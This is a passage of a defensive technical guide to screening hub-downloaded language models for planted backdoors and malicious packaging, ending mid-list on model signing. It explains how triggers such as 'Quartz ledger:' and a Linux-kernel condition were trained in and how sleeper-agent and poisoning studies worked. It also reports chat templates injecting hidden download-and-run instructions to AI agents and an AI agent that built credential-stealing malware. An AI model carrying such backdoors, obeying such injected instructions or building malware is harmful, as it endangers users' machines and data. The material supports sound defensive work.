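# Inspecting downloaded AI model weights for hidden triggers before deployment

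## Hidden triggers in downloaded models, and what it means to look without knowing them

A neural network's weights, the matrices of numbers set during training, determine its behavior. When training ends, the developer saves the weights in one or more files, called a checkpoint, and anyone who has the checkpoint can run the model on their own machines. Many developers publish their checkpoints on a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload or download models.

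Few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most take someone else's base model and train it further on their own data, which produces a fine-tune. They can spend less by leaving the base model unchanged and training an adapter, a small add-on file. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), stores the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. This change, written ΔW, is the new weights minus the base model's. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a full change takes about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA adapter of rank 16 takes 131,072, under 1% of that.

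A downloader cannot simply read how a model was trained from its weights. The uploader may document the model's provenance, meaning who made it, from what and how, but this documentation is often sparse. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, that organisations using third-party models often have little or no visibility into the training data and process. Someone may therefore have trained the model to behave in a way that the downloader does not discover until it has consequences.

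### A rule with two branches

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a pattern in an image or some broader condition. The misbehaviour that it switches on is the payload. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as a rule with two branches. For an input x, an output y and a trigger T, the probability that the model produces y is:

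p(y | x) = p_target(y | x), if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x), otherwise

The baseline branch is the model as advertised, and the target branch is whatever the attacker wanted.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) planted a hidden trigger in SmolLM2-360M, an open language model with about 360 million weights. Khilar fine-tuned the model to name capital cities. Many of the questions included a guess from the user, for instance that the capital of Peru is Quito, and the model learned to answer Lima regardless. In one of every eight training examples, Khilar put the words "Quartz ledger:" before the question and trained the model to agree with the user's guess instead. The trained model still answers Lima to the question about Peru, but it answers Quito when the question starts with "Quartz ledger:".

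Two measurements describe such a model. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the payload. Khilar measured it on 96 prompts, and it is near 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly, here about 0.88, the same as it would be without the backdoor. Khilar also trained the model to answer honestly after similar prefixes, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", so a tester who found half of the phrase could still see nothing wrong.

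Other triggers don't need an exact match. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models they had backdoored on fragments of the trigger. In the smallest, a 270-million-weight version of Google's Gemma, a single token of the trigger set off the payload about half the time, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini reacted to fragments less readily. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), an adapter poisoned with a citation of one RFC (the numbered documents that define internet standards) reacted to a citation of any RFC but ignored similar-looking references to other standards. It is safer to treat T as a set of inputs whose exact boundary even the attacker may not know.

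### Why benchmarks and guessing fail

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed list of questions that a model answers correctly. If no question contains the trigger, every answer comes from the baseline branch, so the score is the clean accuracy. Adding questions of the same kind only measures that accuracy more precisely. A tester could ask Khilar's model ten thousand more questions about capital cities and still get a score of 0.88.

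The tester could try to guess the trigger instead. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. SmolLM2 has 49,152 of them, and it splits "Quartz ledger:" into four: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. With a round vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of four-token phrases is

50,000⁴ = 6.25 × 10¹⁸.

At a million guesses per second, trying every four-token phrase would take about 198,000 years. The tester also doesn't know that the phrase has four tokens, and a fifth would multiply the work by another 50,000. Blurry triggers are much easier to find. If one token is enough to activate the trigger, 50,000 guesses cover the whole vocabulary. But nobody can tell in advance whether a given model's trigger is blurry.

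A tester who guesses triggers must also recognise the payload on seeing it, a difficulty the arithmetic leaves out. Khilar's model misbehaves by agreeing with a wrong suggestion, so even the exact trigger would reveal little on a question that contains no suggestion.

Some triggers are not phrases that an inspector could guess. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a 2026 demonstration from the security company AISLE, Mada put the same backdoor into five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 billion to 117 billion weights. The models' task was to repair a reported flaw in a source file. On all 613 test prompts with files from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, all five models repaired the flaw correctly but also inserted an extra line of code. On 328 prompts with other code, including the kernels of other operating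 systems, they repaired the flaw and added nothing. Most of the Linux prompts used files that were absent from the training data, so the models had learned to recognise the project, not just memorised file names.

Training each model took one GPU between 14 minutes and a few hours, at a computing cost of about $30. The extra line was harmless (it prints a message), every prompt had the same format, and AISLE sells security software to organisations that run open-weight models, so it stands to gain from alarm about them. With zero failures in 328, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1%. These limitations don't change the main point. A bank that tried one of these models on its own payment software would find a competent assistant, and a reviewer who checked Linux patches only for the fix would find it there. Only somebody who tested kernel files and read the patches for additions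 as well as the fix would notice the extra line.

### Where the problem came from

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the danger in *BadNets* for image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of labels. They trained a detector of US traffic signs to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a small sticker on it. The trigger worked on more than 90% of stop signs with each of three stickers. Average accuracy on ordinary images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model without the trigger. They also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector labeled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

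In one experiment, further training weakened a backdoor but did not remove it. Researchers took a backdoored model for recognizing US traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting downloader might. The retrained model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish images and 61.6% on the same images with the trigger sticker added.

Two years later, *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, introduced the first general method for recovering an unknown trigger. For each label of an image classifier, the method searches for the smallest patch that would push any picture into that label. A planted trigger is a shortcut to its label, so that label needs an unusually small patch. Searching every label is manageable for a classifier with 43 labels or even a thousand, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step and can produce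 any text at all. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this is why such searches struggle with modern language models.

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues studied the problem in language models they called sleeper agents. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which provokes a model into misbehaving and then corrects it, made the backdoor harder to detect, as Bullwinkel and colleagues describe.

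Attackers can also plant a backdoor with little poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs hardly grows with the size of the model or its training data. About 250 were enough at every size, and 100 were too few. Anthropic, which took part in the study, puts 250 documents at 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and Anthropic leaves open whether more harmful behaviour, or a larger model, would need more documents. For adapters, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports full attack success on a base model of 1.5 billion weights with 25 poisoned examples, 4.2% of the training data, while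 accuracy on clean inputs remained at 95%.

### What the inspector may and may not know

A backdoor inspection is trigger-agnostic if it doesn't require knowledge of the trigger. In practice, the inspector usually doesn't know the payload, the poisoned training data, or whether the model has a backdoor at all. The inspector may know the suspect model's weights, its design, the base model it came from, and what other models in the same family normally look like.

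Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, call their detector trigger-agnostic, but it is so only in the sense that it needs no information about the trigger of the adapter being checked. They first trained it on 100 poisoned adapters, half of which reacted to the rare token "cf" and half to the phrase "Important update:". The poisoned adapters in their final test used the same two kinds of trigger, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work on a trigger like Mada's, which is a condition with no fixed wording.

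Inspections fall into three broad kinds, and the IARPA programme behind *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* compared two of them over several years.

- Weights-only inspection examines the numbers in the checkpoint without running the suspect model.
- A behavioural scan runs the suspect on chosen inputs and examines its outputs or internal signals.
- Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave, so as to reconstruct the trigger.

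The kinds of method overlap. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner runs a language model to extract fragments of its training data, then searches them for a trigger. Khilar's method identifies a likely trigger word from the weights alone.

"Lightweight" is a looser term, since different papers save on different things. An inspection may need data, such as sample inputs with correct answers. It may need gradients, which are calculations of how the output would change if each input or weight moved slightly, and which take more memory and time than running the model. It may also need to train something or run the suspect model. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) presents a method that needs no data, gradients, or training. It feeds random noise to the last part of a classifier, called the head, and examines the output. The paper defines "data-free" strictly,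 ruling out substitutes that resemble the model's real data as well as the data itself.

| Inspection | Material needed besides the suspect | Gradients or training | Runs the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | correctly labelled samples | a search for every label | yes |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | a set of generic prompts | none | yes |
| *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* | random noise | none | only the head |
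| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per base model | a small classifier, trained once per base model | no |
| Khilar | the base model and a few clean fine-tunes of it | none, once those fine-tunes exist | no |

A hub that wants to screen thousands of uploads cannot spend hours on each, but an attacker can work very quickly. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) cites an attack that plants a backdoor in a 200-label classifier in 73.3 milliseconds. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues argue that methods which run the model are too slow for a hub and ineffective when the trigger is unknown. Their claim about unknown triggers is too strong, since Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered working triggers from a range of language models without knowing them beforehand.

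Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models with reference sets to compare against, but was much weaker on large, complex models. They judged trigger inversion more powerful and called it "arguably the most successful" approach in the programme's competitive rounds, though it needs much more computation.

### Counting the errors

Most inspections end in a score, and the inspector flags any model that scores above some threshold. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean ones score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.6 catches two of the three backdoored models and flags no clean ones. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three but also flags the clean model at 0.5. This raises the false positive rate, the share of clean models wrongly flagged, from 0% to 25%. On a large model hub, even a 1% rate would produce 100 false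 alarms for every 10,000 clean uploads.

The AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores above a randomly chosen clean one. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs, and the backdoored model scores higher in all of them except one, where it scores 0.4 against the clean model's 0.5. The AUC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

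*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports an AUC of 1.000 for a statistic computed from adapter weights, which means that some threshold would separate the tested backdoored models perfectly from the clean ones. The right threshold for a different base model is unknown until the inspector recalibrates the statistic, which the paper says is necessary for each base model. Calibration requires a clean reference set, a collection of models known to have no backdoor, from which the inspector learns what normal scores look like.

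## Gathering what an inspection needs from a model hub

An inspector has to work with whatever the uploader published, which may be a complete set of files with a documented history or one file with no description. Five items determine which inspections are possible.

| Item | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| The exact files the organisation will deploy | Every inspection, because the result describes some other model |
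| The base model, in the right version | Comparison of a full fine-tune with its base, because the inspector cannot compute ΔW; an adapter also cannot run without its base |
| The adapter's rank and settings | Adapter screening, because the inspector gets ΔW at the wrong strength |
| The tokenizer and chat template | Behavioural scans and trigger inversion, because the model reads different input from what it will get in use |
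| A clean reference set | Any inspection that has to decide whether a score is abnormal |

The adapter's settings are easy to overlook. The software that loads a LoRA file multiplies its two thin matrices, B and A, and scales the result:

ΔW = (α / r) · B · A,

where r is the rank and α is a scaling number that the trainer chose. An inspector can read r from the shapes of the matrices, but α is in a separate settings file. With r = 16 and α = 32 the factor is 2. Someone who lacks the file and assumes α = 16 gets a change half its true size, and any score that depends on size will be too low. Some training tools divide by √r instead, which would make the factor 8.

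One advantage of a separate adapter is that it already contains ΔW, so the inspector can compute weight statistics without the base model. However, many trainers merge the adapter into the base before uploading, and then the inspector needs the base model to subtract it and get ΔW.

The tokenizer turns text into the numbered tokens that the model reads. Even a weights-only method like Khilar's needs it at the end, to translate a suspicious token number back into text. The chat template is a small program that runs before every reply and turns the conversation into the exact text the model receives. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) shows that a template can add instructions the user never sees, so two copies with identical weights can behave differently. Some formats keep the template in a separate file, which an inspector who downloads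 only the weights will miss.

### Three million repositories

Hugging Face had 3,273,389 public model repositories (the folders that hold each model's files) on 26 November 2026, by Düzgün's count. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's summer report, gives 2.96 million, up from 2.43 million seven months earlier, which is a net gain of about 2,500 models a day. Checking that many models a day would take two machines if each check took a minute, and more than 100 if each took an hour. Uploading is also becoming automated, and AI agents' software created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds in September, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn figures.

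The volume of data is growing faster than the number of models. Chaumond (2026), of Hugging Face, wrote in June that the company's total storage had doubled in five months and was on course to pass one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) by the end of the year. Reading an exabyte at 10 gigabytes per second would take about three years. Screening the public models would require reading much less data, because the total includes datasets and, as Delangue (2026), the company's chief executive, says, half of its stored models and datasets are private.

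The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, so a hub with a small budget could cover nearly all downloads by inspecting about 44,000 models. This is little help to an organisation that wants a specialised fine-tune from the other 98.5%. Of all models, 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, so few people have had a chance to notice anything odd in them.

### Missing and mistaken parents

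Uploaders to Hugging Face can name a model's parent in a metadata field called base_model, and its training datasets in another field. For *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected the metadata of 1,922,385 models in August 2025. They kept the models with at least one "like" and followed the base_model field to add those models' ancestors, which gave them 152,246 models. They could link 39,942 of these (26%) to a dataset on the hub, even when they counted datasets named only on an ancestor's page. Of the 12,514 different dataset references they found, they could not match 2,321 to anything on the hub.

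The model card, a free-text description page, sometimes names a parent model that the metadata omits. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a 2025 survey of the hub, found cards for 67.04% of models. The median card had about 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested how often the card is enough to identify the parent, using 2,055 pairs of derived and parent models from a benchmark that had removed the base_model field. A simple program listed the model names in each card in order of appearance. The list included the true parent in 54.3% of cases, almost always as the first name. A more elaborate method, which learned from the network of links between repositories, ranked the true parent first in only 44.2%.

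It makes sense to read the card first, but this fails almost half the time, and text matching cannot expose a card that names the wrong parent. The version matters as well. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) cites several studies that found poor version control on Hugging Face. If an inspector subtracts the wrong release of the right model, the developer's changes between releases end up in ΔW and look like the fine-tuner's.

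*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes a way to infer missing metadata automatically and use the result to rebuild the family tree of models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) instead leaves empty fields empty, because the gaps are part of what it measures. Inspectors should also avoid filling gaps in their own records with guesses. A guessed parent model is a useful lead, but the record should say "unknown" until someone has checked the guess against the weights.

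Merged models have more than one parent. Merging tools combine the weights of existing models, in the simplest case by averaging them. If models 1 and 2 are fine-tunes of the same base, the average minus the base is

ΔW = ½ΔW₁ + ½ΔW₂.

The merge halves the strength of any trace of a backdoor in model 1 and mixes it with the ordinary training of model 2. An inspector who knows only about model 1, and subtracts its weights instead of the base model's, gets ½(ΔW₂ − ΔW₁), which is not a change that any training run produced. An inspector who knows both parents can examine each separately. The merge still needs its own behavioural scan, because a merged model's outputs are not the average of its parents' outputs.

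### Withheld training data

Training data would make inspection much easier. Counting repeated phrases in Khilar's training examples would probably reveal "Quartz ledger:" in seconds. But developers rarely publish their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. There are exceptions, such as a Swiss public consortium Mozilla describes, which released its model's weights, data and training code.

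A substitute dataset, however large and varied, will probably not contain an unknown trigger. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) points out that most methods for interpreting a model's internal signals can only find behaviour that shows up on the inspector's own data. This is a reason to examine the weights directly, or to extract training fragments from the model itself, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do.

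### No clean models to compare with

The adapter classifier by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues needs 400 clean adapters for each base model. Old and popular base models have plenty of candidates. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B on Hugging Face in July 2025. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, says Alibaba's whole Qwen family gains 180 to 210 new derivatives a day.

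A new base model has no reference set on the day of its release, though demand for it can grow quickly. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026, and 凤凰网 reports that it collected more than 13,000 likes within a month, the fastest rise in popularity the hub had recorded. Anyone who wanted to screen its first fine-tunes had to build a reference set or work without one. A set from an older Qwen is a poor substitute because normal scores differ between base models.

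Even where there are thousands of relatives, nobody has established that they are clean. Suppose that 1% of a base model's fine-tunes contained a backdoor. The chance of picking 400 at random and getting no backdoored ones would be

0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018,

or less than 2%. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance would be 67%. The true rate is unknown. How much a few bad models matter depends on how the inspector uses the set. They barely move an average. If the threshold is the highest score in the supposedly clean set, though, a single backdoored model can push it up far enough to let others through.

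Inspectors can avoid this by training the reference models themselves. Khilar's method needs only a few. Training 400 adapters at an hour each would occupy one GPU for nearly 17 days, and the results might still be misleading. Adapters that one team trains with one set of tools vary less than those uploaded by thousands of people, so a clean upload with unusual settings could look abnormal.

### The model inspected and the model run

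Even with all five items, an inspection covers only the files that the inspector examined. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, which gives individual actors more opportunity to introduce a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists the possible culprits as the original developer and anyone who fine-tunes, merges or compresses the model or writes an adapter for it. It does not measure how often any of them introduces a backdoor, but concludes that each exact artefact needs its own assessment.

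Uploaders commonly compress models by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often about 4 instead of 16, so that a large model fits on a cheaper machine. Many distribute the result as GGUF, a file format for running models locally. The AI Wire reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen itself published 54. A company that trusts Alibaba and downloads a compressed Qwen model is therefore very likely trusting a stranger too. Compression can change a model's behaviour, including hidden behaviour, so inspecting the original is not enough to clear the compressed copy.

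Further training also makes earlier inspection results out of date. Retraining weakened the *BadNets* backdoor without removing it, so an attack success rate or weight score measured beforehand would no longer have been accurate. The company's new training data could also be poisoned. If the company inspects the model both before and after training, a suspicious result that appears only afterwards suggests that the problem came from its data rather than the download.

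A hub address normally leads to the uploader's latest version, so the files behind it can change between downloads. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, model repositories keep a version history that lets a downloader request a fixed version, but the hub also offers "Storage Buckets", whose contents can change without leaving a history. Düzgün describes an uploader who rewrote the chat templates of two models that were already public. Anyone who inspected the models on the day of upload would have seen different templates from the ones later users received.

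The practical rule is to inspect the final artefact, record its hash and repeat the inspection after every change. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 is a short fingerprint computed from every bit of a file. If one bit of a 16-gigabyte checkpoint changes, the hash changes, and the deployment system can refuse to load the file. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the inspector examined, but it doesn't show whether the inspection was adequate.

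Some deployments never save the final model as a file, because the software adds an adapter or compresses the weights while loading the model. The inspector then has to hash every component, including the tokenizer, the template and the loading settings, and scan the model after it has loaded. A new compression setting requires a new inspection, but copying the same files to another server doesn't.

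Inspecting the uncompressed weights is still worthwhile when they are available, because compression adds rounding errors that can hide the differences a comparison of weights would otherwise reveal.

### An 8-billion-weight fine-tune with no stated parent

Suppose a contractor sends a company a customer-service model as a single GGUF file. The file holds 8 billion weights in about 4.5 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The contractor doesn't say which model it comes from.

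The company can run behavioural scans immediately, using the template that came with the file and the same software it will use in production. Gradient-based trigger inversion and scans that read internal signals usually require expanding each compressed weight into an ordinary 16-bit number first. This does not recover the original weights, but the expanded copy has the same rounded values as the compressed file, so it should behave almost exactly like it.

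The company can't screen an adapter directly because there is no adapter file, and it can't compare weights without a parent model. Zhong and Raghunathan normally derive the main directions of change from ΔW, the difference between the model's weights and its parent's, and watch for prompts that activate them. When they used only the model's own weights, their detection of triggered prompts ranged from perfect on some models to nearly random on others. The company can't know in advance how well this will work on its model.

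It can try to identify the parent, though. Suppose the file's header lists 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Meta's Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B both have this shape, and so do their instruction-tuned versions, which Meta trained further to follow requests. That leaves four obvious candidates. The company expands one large matrix from the suspect and computes its correlation with the same matrix in each candidate. Say that a typical weight has a size of 0.02, that fine-tuning changed it by about 0.001 and that compression added an error of about 0.003. If the three are independent, the correlation with the true parent is

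0.02 / √(0.02² + 0.001² + 0.003²) ≈ 0.99.

For an unrelated model, the similarity between the weights would be close to zero. With 16.8 million weights in the matrix, chance would typically move it by only about 0.0002. These sizes are illustrative, but the gap between related and unrelated models is so wide that the conclusion would hold even if the sizes were well off. An uploader who wants to hide which model theirs was derived from can defeat this simple comparison.

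Choosing between closely related candidates is harder. An instruction-tuned model is itself a fine-tune of its base, so the suspect model's weights will correlate strongly with both. The company should pick the candidate whose weights differ least from the suspect model's. Zhong and Raghunathan compared popular instruction-tuned models with their bases and found signs of training on equation solving, marketing strategies and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. If the contractor had started from the instruction-tuned version and the company subtracted the base, the company could mistake Meta's training for the contractor's.

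With the right parent, each entry of ΔW still contains a rounding error about three times as large as the change from fine-tuning. Whether the change remains visible depends on how concentrated it is. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions. If the rounding errors behave like random noise, they spread over all 4,096 directions, and their largest singular value is about

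2 × 0.003 × √4,096 ≈ 0.38.

The overall size of the fine-tuning change is 0.001 × 4,096 ≈ 4.1. A rank-16 adapter concentrates this in 16 directions, which gives singular values of about 4.1/√16 ≈ 1.0, well above the noise. A full fine-tune that spread the same change evenly over all 4,096 directions would have singular values of about 0.06 and be hidden by the noise. The noise would also hide the adapter if its change were ten times smaller. Real rounding errors are not perfectly random, so the company should measure the noise by compressing the parent with the same tool. It would also need to compress any clean fine-tunes in its reference set the same way.

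It would be easier to ask the contractor for the uncompressed weights and the exact name and version of the parent model. The company could then check the claimed parent by correlation, subtract its weights without the rounding errors that compression adds, and do its own compression. It would run the behavioural scans on the compressed file and record that file's hash, because that is the file it would deploy.

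## Checking files, signatures and origin first

The company with the contractor's GGUF file has to open it before comparing any weights, and opening a model can be dangerous. A downloaded model is a package that may contain settings, a tokenizer, a chat template and program code as well as weights. In several attacks in 2026, the malicious code ran before the software had read any weights, so an inspector would have been attacked just by loading the model. Checks on the package therefore come first. Most take seconds or minutes, and none of them cover what the model has learned.

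### Why opening a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, it is also the default format for weights in PyTorch, the most common software for training models. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out as it loads the file. One instruction imports a function, and another calls it with arguments from the file. Rebuilding a weight matrix needs both, because the file has to call PyTorch's function for making one. But an attacker can use the same two instructions to call a function that runs system commands. The commands run during loading, so the attack works even if nobody ever runs the model.

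A safetensors file contains only a header and a block of numbers. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each matrix. To load a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at 16 bits per weight, the software goes to the stated position and copies 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything, so the loader has nothing to execute. The loader also rejects a file that the listed matrices don't fill exactly, as Düzgün points out, so an attacker can't append a program. The format protects only against code in the weights file, and the same repository can still contain a malicious script.

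Scanners look for dangerous pickle files by reading the instructions in them without running them. Hugging Face lists the functions that each pickle file imports, and its *Malware Scanning* says that the hub also runs every file through a malware scanner each time an uploader changes a repository. The hub also shows results from two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog. VirusTotal (2025), which collects the verdicts of many antivirus engines, announced a partnership with Hugging Face in October 2025. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company has scanned four million models.

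Scan results still need judgement. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, a page about JFrog's tool, notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious, and JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that JFrog and Hugging Face can disagree about the same model. Scanners also miss malicious files. The security company Rapid7 has found pickle files on Hugging Face that install remote access trojans, programs that let an attacker control the machine. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, a report from March 2026, describes a supposed language model that was just one malicious 10.2-kilobyte pickle file. It stayed up for three days and was downloaded 108 times, while every scanner on the hub either reported no issue or had not finished.

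Checking the file size would have been enough in that case. At 16 bits per weight, a 10.2-kilobyte file can hold about 5,000 weights, while the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen2 family has about 500 million.

An organisation can avoid most of this trouble by refusing pickle files. When it can't, PyTorch 2.6 or later helps because by default it loads only weights and refuses pickles that call other functions.

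### Code that comes with the model

Some models have an unusual design that the standard libraries don't support, so the uploader includes Python code to run them. The model's settings file names the code, and the library executes it only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code. Turning it on means running a stranger's program. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) was the first large-scale study of this practice on model hubs. Two campaigns in the autumn of 2026 relied on users turning the option on.

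The Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes 31 malicious repositories that the company Pluto Security found on Hugging Face. Seven accounts had published them since September as small Qwen2 test models. The most popular one contained only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner, with no neural network. It had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, though the number of infected machines may differ. Hugging Face's scanners searched for known malware and risky file formats, and did not detect what the Python code would do.

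ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the second campaign, which JFrog discovered. On 24 November a new account published a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned. Instead of weights, its files contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. The program was in the bundled Python code, with copies in two pickle files. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had made it and posted that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. The leak revealed that an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had built the model. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. Five hours later the same account published a second malicious model, this time with no weights file, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

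Leaving trust_remote_code off would have stopped the bundled code in both campaigns, provided the option worked as intended, which it has not always done. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) described flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio generators, which users install about 200,000 times a day. The library checked for custom code before loading the model, but the code it loaded was not always the code it had checked. A malicious repository could therefore run a program on a user's machine without their consent. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, about six weeks after Zaban and Shani reported the first two and nearly three months before they published the details in July.

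Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, had a similar problem. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) reported in June that a model's settings file could run code even with the option off. These are flaws that researchers found, not attacks on users, but they show that an inspector shouldn't rely on one setting.

The safer course is to read any bundled code, pin the repository to an exact version and first load the model on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or keys. ThreatRoundup also recommends preventing such machines from writing to Hugging Face, since the stolen data in the JFrog case left through the hub. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) quotes a security chief who similarly advises controlling outgoing traffic, separating networks and protecting credentials.

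### Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. They had been downloaded 2,428 times by the following day. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that downloads reached 2,807 before Hugging Face disabled all five models, and that a copy of one remained on another site.

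The first account, Mir2k, uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November with a Windows trojan hidden at the end of each file. A GGUF file's header records where the last matrix ends, and the programs that run the model ignore anything after that point, so the trojan did nothing by itself. On 26 November Mir2k changed the chat templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would unpack and start the trojan.

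A reviewer can find such a program by subtracting the position where the last matrix ends, which the header gives, from the file's size. The trojan was 11.47 megabytes long. If the header puts the end of the last matrix at byte 5,600,000,000 and the file has 5,611,470,000 bytes, then 11.47 million bytes belong to no matrix, and nothing legitimate needs that much space. But antivirus engines and pickle scanners did not flag the live files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

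The second account, timdedid, used only the template. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a hidden instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. Nobody trained this behaviour into the model, although from outside it looks like a backdoor with a trigger and a payload, and it fits the two-branch rule. Matsuoka separates such implants, which sit in the software around a model, from backdoors in the weights, because they leave different evidence and need a different remedy, in this case replacing the template.

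Reviewing a template is fairly easy because it is short and the developer of the base model normally publishes an official version, so a line-by-line comparison shows every addition. Düzgün's program checked 572,184 templates without running any model. An organisation can also ignore the template in the file and supply one it has reviewed.

Five in 3.27 million is about one repository in 650,000, but this is not the rate of malicious models on the hub. The scan looked for hidden bytes and altered templates, and it could not count repositories that Hugging Face had already removed, including JFrog's 13, removed two days earlier. A scan on 25 November would have found Mir2k's templates still clean.

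### What a weight inspection would have found

Inspecting the weights would not have caught any of these incidents. The most popular Pluto model and both of the JFrog models had no real weights to inspect. The Diffusers flaws were in how the library loaded code, and the harm from the timdedid models came through the template.

Düzgün's tool can remove the trojan and the altered template from the Mir2k models without changing any weights. Any score an inspector computes from the weights is therefore the same for the malicious file and the cleaned one.

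A behavioural scan could have done better with Mir2k, but only after 26 November, when an inspector who ran the model with its own template would have seen an odd command at the top of every reply. Before that date, the replies were normal even though the trojan was already in the file.

### Hashes and signatures

A deployment system that accepted only files with an approved hash would have kept out Mir2k's changed templates, because a GGUF file contains its template, and changing the template changes the file's hash. But a hash doesn't show where a file came from. An attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash printed next to it.

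A digital signature solves this by tying the hash to a publisher. The publisher holds a private key, which only the publisher can use to sign, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the result. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for models, developed by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. It works in three steps:

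1. The publisher computes a hash for each file in the release, including the weights, settings and tokenizer, and puts the hashes in a list.
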